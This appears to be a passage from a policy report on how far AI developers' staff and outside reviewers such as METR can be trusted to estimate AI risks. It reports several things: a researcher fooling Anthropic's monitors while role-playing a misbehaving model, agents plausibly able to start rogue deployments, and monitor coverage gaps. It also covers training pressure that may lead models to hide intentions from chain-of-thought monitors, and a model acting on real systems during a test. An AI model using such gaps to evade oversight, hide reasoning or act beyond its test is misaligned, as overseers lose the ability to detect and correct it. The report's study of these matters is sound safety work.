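Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone put strong pressure on them, but noted that an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

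Following up only the high answers can bias the result even without any pressure. Suppose 100 employees take a survey like this one. Twenty believe the chance is at least 50%, 80 believe it is lower, and a fifth of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The organisers will see 32 high answers, 16 of them mistakes. If they speak to all 32 people and correct the mistakes, 16 high answers will remain. The follow-up is worth doing, since 16 is closer than 32 to the true figure of 20, but the final count is too low because nobody contacts the four people who ticked the low box by mistake.

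Anthropic also miscounted. One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, and the company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic should have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

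The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety category, and its opening line said that staff's answers would help rule that category in or out. The most important question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor problems.

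Even accurate answers to this question would have left part of the risk unexamined. If AI ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, it would not have replaced the researchers, but it might still speed up progress enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The staff's conclusion was right as far as anyone can tell, but their survey gave outsiders little reason to believe it.

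### Motive or poor calibration

Even people with no company to protect can be badly wrong about how AI affects their work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

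This is the main reason METR doubts that staff can answer such surveys accurately, and it has nothing to do with shares or loyalty. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Opus 4.6, so we can infer little about Anthropic's staff from the slowdown. But the programmers misjudged work they had just finished, while Anthropic asked its staff to predict what a model would be able to do in three months with software that did not exist yet.

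The programmers overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they would overstate what the model could do, and so overstate the risk, which is the opposite of the error that would suit Anthropic. The programmers thought their tasks had taken 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, when they had really taken 1.19 times as long, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. The median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the model had doubled their productivity, and the answers ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. If respondents were off by the same factor, a reported doubling would be a real gain of only about a third. Nobody knows whether the error is that large at Anthropic, but loyalty to the company and poor calibration could partly cancel out there.

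The survey's designers also had a stake. The coarse answer options, the leading heading, the follow-up of high answers only and the miscounted reply all made a low-risk conclusion easier to reach. Motive becomes a more plausible explanation when several mistakes favour the same side. But METR was checking whether the evidence supported a claim of very low risk, so it was more likely to notice mistakes that understated the risk than mistakes that exaggerated it. Anthropic also told METR about the missing answer, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide it. The follow-up has an innocent explanation too, since it is natural to check surprising answers first.

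Anthropic could easily test whether the survey's wording affected the answers by sending half its technical staff the original and the other half a version with a neutral title and heading. If the neutral version produced higher estimates, the original wording had been lowering them. Sixteen people are too few for this comparison, but Anthropic has thousands of employees. It could also follow up a random selection of low answers along with the high ones, and have someone outside the company hold the conversations.

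### From a survey to one person's judgment

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff and published their first answers without following them up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall in "a clarifying dialogue", as they had the previous time. It described the results as consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out that it could, and he thought they did not.

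The two surveys gave similar results, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. Five of 16 people (31%) gave a high first answer for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) did for Mythos Preview. Staff may have raised their idea of what an entry-level researcher does, or the survey may be too crude to detect a large improvement. Chance could also hide a real change. Even if the 18 were a random sample of the staff, the share of all staff who would give a high answer could be from about 13% to 51%.

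Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers, especially senior ones, based on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying its safety policy. The officer had talked to employees and watched their work. The company called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was hard to show to others. It was also less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. An officer can learn more by talking to many people than a short form would reveal. But readers cannot tell how the officer weighed what employees said, or whether someone else would have reached the same view.

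Staff also had to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research as a whole. Anthropic's threshold was AI doubling the pace of progress. Its models had recently been improving at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the comparison started. After interviewing the people involved about whether AI had helped much, the company attributed the faster improvement to human discoveries. Those people were best placed to know, but they also had a reason to credit themselves, and their employer had an interest in the same answer.

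Another argument depended on a conversion from productivity to progress. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this increased the pace of progress by less than a factor of two, partly because research also needs computing power, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress P grows as a power e of productivity U, then

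P = Uᵉ

A doubling at U = 40 implies that e is about 0.19, and the reported U = 4 then gives P ≈ 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same survey answers would give P = 2, the threshold. Staff who disagreed about e could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same productivity figures. Economists and other outsiders could help to estimate e, because it depends on how research responds to more labour and computing power, which they have studied in other industries.

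Anthropic also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. The company acknowledged that checking only the positive claims created some selection bias. Like the earlier follow-up, this investigation could correct overstatements but would not find contributions that nobody had noticed.

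### Higher ratings and a reworded threshold

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), for August, covered the company's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that its models cause severe harm by acting against people's intentions. In April, it had rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

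Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people had argued on both sides. That detail comes from an assessment of the draft, which Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, write with access to internal messages and documents. If Anthropic's staff always gave the convenient answer, the company would not have raised the rating against its own arguments. But the change did little to hurt Anthropic, since "low" did not stop it from using or selling its models.

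It is also hard to tell how large the change was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company strictly defines "very low", "low" and "medium", and would have been inclined to choose "medium" himself. If "very low" means 1 in 10,000 to one employee and 1 in 100 to another, they can agree on the rating while their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Nobody can check such a rating against events or put it in a node. Publishing a range of probabilities, with the number of staff who chose each part of it, would solve both problems.

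Anthropic also changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had called the company's judgment on novel weapons "much less clear" than before.

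There is a reasonable argument for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, and a good search engine might meet it. If a shortage of experts is what stops people from making such weapons, then AI that can stand in for an expert is the right thing to watch for. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries that the new wording leaves out other ways AI could help. He also argues that companies should keep to their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because they will be tempted to find excuses as a release approaches. The timing of the change makes that worry hard to dismiss. If a company redefines a limit when its models come close to it, the company's conclusion can change even though its staff report exactly what they believe.

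The threshold for automated research changed too, and Anthropic rated that risk as low, with less confidence than before. It said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By then, Mowshowitz writes, a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers thought AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. The company also had a new test, in which a model tries to find the root causes of problems its researchers had already solved. Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would solve about 85%. The test is more objective than a survey, but employees chose both the problems and the 85% figure.

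Anthropic had also started to ask about fields other than AI, which METR had suggested in May. But the evidence was thin. The estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic's staff about the company's early-warning threshold, a factor of two, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

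### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading developers also leave such judgments largely to their own staff. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide whether to accept it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model meets one of the framework's thresholds if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. To apply that threshold, someone has to judge how much AI improves researchers' work, and the programmers in METR's trial were bad at judging how much it improved their own.

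The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts more weight on tests. The company sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it has a dangerous capability, and examines the model more closely when it reaches one. This leaves employees less room to bias their answers when they assess a model, since a score is either above the threshold or below it. Employees still choose the tests, set the thresholds and interpret what happens once a model passes one. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that this interpretation matters most, because the company relied on staff judgment instead of the test once the model scored 0.613 against a limit of 0.6.

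### Which nodes staff can fill in

Whether to trust a developer's staff depends on which node they are estimating. For instance, forecasting AI progress well would not qualify an engineer to estimate how many terrorist groups want a biological weapon. The table groups the main quantities by who holds the relevant evidence.

| Quantity | Who should supply it | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
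| Share of traffic that safeguards cover | Staff | Outsiders sample the traffic and look for gaps |
| How much people use the AI model, and for what | Staff | Usage records |
| Conditions during tests | Staff | Transcripts and software settings |
| How many attackers there are and what they try | Outsiders | Past attacks, police and intelligence records |
| Harm from a successful attack | Outsiders | Insurance, economic and public-health data |
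| Chance that attackers get past the safeguards | Both | Paid attacks by outside teams |
| How much the AI model helps an attacker | Both | Trials with and without the model |
| How much AI speeds up research | Both | Timed tasks and measures of overall progress |

Staff should give measurements where they can, because impressions leave more room for bias. Asked whether they would notice an AI model sabotaging their work, they might sincerely say "almost certainly". Mowshowitz relays some of the actual figures for Anthropic's internal monitoring. One monitor covers a 25% sample of the cases where a model working through common coding software might take an impactful action. A second stage then filters out false alarms, and in two cases it also discarded most of the real ones. Suppose the first stage catches 90% of the bad actions in its sample and the second stage keeps 40% of those. The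 chance of catching any one bad action is then

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 9%

If a model took ten such actions independently, the chance of catching at least one would be about 61%. Other safeguards would raise that chance, but a model that knew which actions went unmonitored could lower it. Outsiders can see how the estimate was calculated and dispute each number separately.

Even for these nodes, staff know only about the gaps they have found. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the record-keeping. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. When Anthropic rated its risks in February, the gap was still open and nobody had considered those platforms as a source of risk, so any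 employee who estimated the filters' coverage that month would have been wrong without intending to mislead. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its February risk rating from very low to low.

Staff can be wrong about test conditions too. In April 2026 one of Anthropic's models acted against real computer systems during a test, apparently treating them as part of a simulation. Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nobody at the company noticed for about three months (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic started checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Motive may have played a part, since a company has little reason to search for problems that would delay it, but so may a lack of time. Either way, outsiders should help decide where to look for problems, even if only staff can count them.

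Staff have much less of an advantage in estimating attackers' behaviour. They see suspicious accounts on their own service, and should share what they learn, but they don't see groups that use other tools or have not started yet. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's estimates for novel biological weapons. For each well-resourced group, the company put the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that the group then uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten groups, the total is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he quotes.

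The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and most of the uncertainty is about what governments and terrorists would do. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates for attempts and for use are both too low, given the history of state weapons programmes. He isn't a specialist in biological weapons either. Historians of those programmes, intelligence analysts and biologists would be better people to ask, and none of them would need access to an unreleased AI model. But the chance that an attempt succeeds depends partly on how much the model helps, so staff and biologists should estimate it together.

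When a node needs both kinds of knowledge, the modeller can split it so that each group answers the part it knows about. Suppose a developer's staff find that a filter covers 95% of traffic and blocks 90% of harmful requests in tests. They might conclude that an attacker's chance of success is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

That would be right for someone who sends one request at random. A determined group will search for the uncovered 5% and will try many ways around the filter. Suppose outside security specialists, who have studied how such groups work, put the chance of finding an uncovered route at 30%, and the chance of beating the filter otherwise at 40%. The estimate becomes

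0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%

The staff's measurements are correct in both calculations, and the specialists need those measurements to judge how hard the search would be. But if the staff had done the whole calculation themselves, they would have estimated the risk at a quarter of the specialists' figure, only because they treated an attacker as an average user.

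## Can outside review correct a developer's estimates?

Outside reviewers can correct a developer's estimates, but how well they do depends on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier industrial plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, done by an auditor the plant chose and paid. The rules for auditors were strict on paper: the regulator had to recertify them every two years, they could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their licence over an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

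Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years. Each of these plants had to use a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

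Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. The new terms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more accurate at the plants that had not hired them. Average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015.

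The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. The fixed fee was probably not enough by itself, since the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even on a flat fee. The false reports in Gujarat look deliberate. Under the old system, auditors put nearly three-quarters of plants just below the particle limit, where only 19% belonged. Repeat visits and pay for accuracy deter people who know the right answer from misreporting it, but they may do less to correct a reviewer who sincerely shares a developer's optimism.

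Repeat checks also work only when there is something to measure. Engineers can sample the same chimney twice, and a second team can repeat a test of an AI model's safeguards, but nobody can measure the chance that a terrorist group will try to build a new biological weapon.

### The terms of METR's reviews

Anthropic chose its own reviewer, METR, as the plants in Gujarat used to choose theirs. METR published three reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

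For that review, Anthropic gave METR the full report, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public, along with a critique by its own staff and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that no one had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published.

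All three reviews were covered by a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read each one before publication. It could also veto publication of the two 2026 reviews. METR says it aims to limit this control to removing sensitive information. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared.

| Published | Risk reviewed | Changes from Anthropic's check before publication | Criticisms METR dropped after revisions | METR's conclusion |
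| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | None | 3 significant and 8 minor, net of new ones | Very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | METR reworded one minor criticism | 2 significant and 6 minor | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | None | 1 significant and 1 minor, for expected revisions | Very low |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says the one rewording made a passage reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, but did not affect any major conclusion. The veto may still have made METR more cautious while writing, which nobody could detect from the published text. Even so, METR wrote in May that Anthropic's evidence, including its staff survey, was inadequate.

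### What the reviews changed

METR's questions led to at least one important correction. Developers can check for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave its intentions out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

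In the March review, METR questioned a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic replied privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The reply made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The report's readers would not have learned any of this without the review.

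*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) largely agrees with its reviewers, though it does not endorse all of their concerns.

METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews, one covering the report as first submitted and one covering the revised report. METR (2026) recommends the first version, which is a good rule for any reviewer to follow. If only the second version appeared, readers would see few faults and could not tell how many the company had missed on its own.

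METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it could not publish the company's answers to its list of assumptions. A developer that wanted to mislead a reviewer could leave out an awkward experiment, and the reviewer might never know to ask about it.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in all three reviews, but for Opus 4.6 it relied partly on the model's record since release, which no reviewer can have before a model is released. METR did not review the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, a field in which it says it lacks expertise.

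### One assessment of four companies

In May 2026 METR also published a broader assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and *Progress Report* (METR, 2026) summarises the results.

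METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

For this project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same, since monitors can read their reasoning. This exercise was closer to the repeat visits in Gujarat than to a review of a written report, because METR produced the evidence itself.

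Assessing four companies together should make a reviewer less dependent on any one of them. It also separates the review from the release of a particular model, when the pressure to finish is greatest. But all four took part voluntarily and could presumably decline next time. METR wrote the summary for its supporters, so its claim that the assessment is the most rigorous of its kind to date may be partly promotional.

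### Who can insist on a review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic (2026), a policy change in April 2026 let the Trust request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time. METR published a review in November, but only of the section on automated research.

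If the Trust makes no request, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the "highly capable" condition as a very high bar.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Whether outside review is compulsory therefore depends on the estimate that outsiders would most want to check. If staff underestimate how much AI speeds up their work, the report will be wrong and the company won't have to let outsiders review it. A fixed date would be a safer trigger for review because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the risk.

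The terms of a compulsory review are better than those METR worked under. The reviewer receives a nearly complete report within a week of the trustees receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no established organisations or procedures for this kind of work.

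The law does little to strengthen outside review. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. California's SB 53, signed two months later, doesn't require large developers to hire outside assessors, but they must publish their approach to using them and state how far outsiders were involved with each new model. Neither the Code nor SB 53 makes an outsider's estimate binding on the company.

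### What employees can tell a reviewer

To find out what a company has left out, reviewers need its employees to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken. The dismissals may make such conversations harder.

The public record doesn't settle which account is right, but both give other employees a reason to tell a reviewer less. Criticism itself is risky if the researchers are right, and even if the company is right, a sincere concern about safety will not protect someone who shares the wrong information.

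Suppose one employee in ten knows of a serious problem. A reviewer who interviews one employee at random has a 10% chance of hearing about it, if everyone speaks freely. Interviewing 20 raises the chance to 88%. If only a quarter of those who know would mention the problem, the chance with 20 interviews falls to 40%.

Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff from retaliation if they report violations of the policy, and says that non-disparagement agreements won't stop people from raising safety concerns. These commitments make it easier to criticize the company, but employees may still not know which confidential facts they can share with a reviewer. A company could resolve this by telling all staff in writing, before a review begins, which reviewers they may speak to and about what. It could also let the reviewer choose whom to interview, with no managers present and no record of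 who said what.

### Proposals for more independent review

Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed several ways to make outside reviewers more independent. They thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a research priority. Random assignment would help even if every evaluator were honest, because a developer that can choose its evaluator can choose a lenient one.

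Suppose five evaluators would honestly put the yearly risk of a billion-dollar attack at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1.0%, and a developer has promised not to release an AI model if the risk is above 0.5%. A developer that knows the evaluators' past work can pick the one who would say 0.2% and release the model, while a campaign group that pays for its own review can pick the one who would say 1.0%. Choosing the evaluator at random would give the model a 40% chance of passing, with an average estimate of 0.6%. Hiring all five would be better, since the spread of their answers would show how uncertain the estimate is.

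Assigning reviewers at random requires a pool of qualified people, and AI has very few. A rule against advising and auditing the same company could shrink that pool further, depending on what counts as advice. Published recommendations like METR's seem harmless because anyone can see them. A paid contract to design a company's safeguards would be a much better reason to bar someone from judging whether those safeguards work.

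Repeat checks would be easier to adopt. Suppose a risk report contains 30 measurements, three of them badly wrong, and a second evaluator repeats six at random. The chance of catching at least one of the errors is

1 − (24 × 23 × 22) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 50%

If a developer didn't know which six of the 30 nodes the evaluator would check, it would have a reason to estimate all of them accurately. Nodes without measurements, such as the number of attackers, would need a second panel of experts instead.

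The workshop also supported safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has found a fix. Participants warned that without it, companies and evaluators may keep quiet to avoid being sued or blamed. The protection would need limits, or a developer might disclose a danger mainly to escape responsibility for it.

Some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the participants favoured giving different audiences different amounts of information. The public might see the steps in a risk model, while a trusted technical body would also see the probabilities and the evidence behind them. The participants pointed to a NASA programme that collects aviation safety reports because companies hesitated to share data directly with their regulator.

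Nobody has tested any of these proposals in AI. Random assignment has the best evidence behind it, but the Gujarat trial tested it only together with central payment, repeat visits and rewards for accuracy.

### What reviewers have at stake

Outside reviewers also have a stake in what they find. METR needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, and it relies on donors. An evaluator whose donors worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming finding. Individual reviewers may also hope for a job at one of the companies they assess, where they could earn far more.

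Anthropic's policy addresses some of these interests by excluding organisations with a financial interest in the company, as well as individual reviewers who own a share of it or have close personal relationships with its staff. The same rules apply to the reviewers' managers. The policy has no rule about reviewers who hope to join the company soon. Barring reviewers from joining for a year or two after a review would reduce the temptation to favour a prospective employer, but it would also make reviewers harder to recruit.

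The policy also says that reviewers should not "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. An evaluator with independent donors would meet that standard even if it needed the companies' permission for nearly all its important work. Guaranteed access would make such an evaluator more independent, because a company could not punish a harsh review by denying access for the next one.

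Judging by its record, METR doesn't appear to have let either kind of stake decide its conclusions. A reviewer anxious to keep its access would probably not have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and one that needed to find danger would probably not have agreed that the risk was very low. A sceptic could reply that criticising the argument while accepting the conclusion suits a reviewer with both stakes, but the simpler explanation is that Opus 4.6 posed little risk and Anthropic had argued for this badly.

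METR and the safety staff at AI companies could also share mistaken assumptions, since they read each other's research and worry about many of the same dangers. Random assignment within that community would not remove an error everyone in it shares. Adding reviewers from fields such as insurance, aviation safety or intelligence might remove it, if METR or a similar group helped them with the technical evidence.

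Reviewers could also write down their own probabilities before reading the developer's conclusion, using only the test results and a description of the safeguards. METR began each of these reviews with Anthropic's written case, so it may have anchored on the company's rating. A gap between the reviewer's independent estimate and the developer's would show where to look for a mistake. If the developer published both, readers could also see how far the review had moved the developer's estimate.
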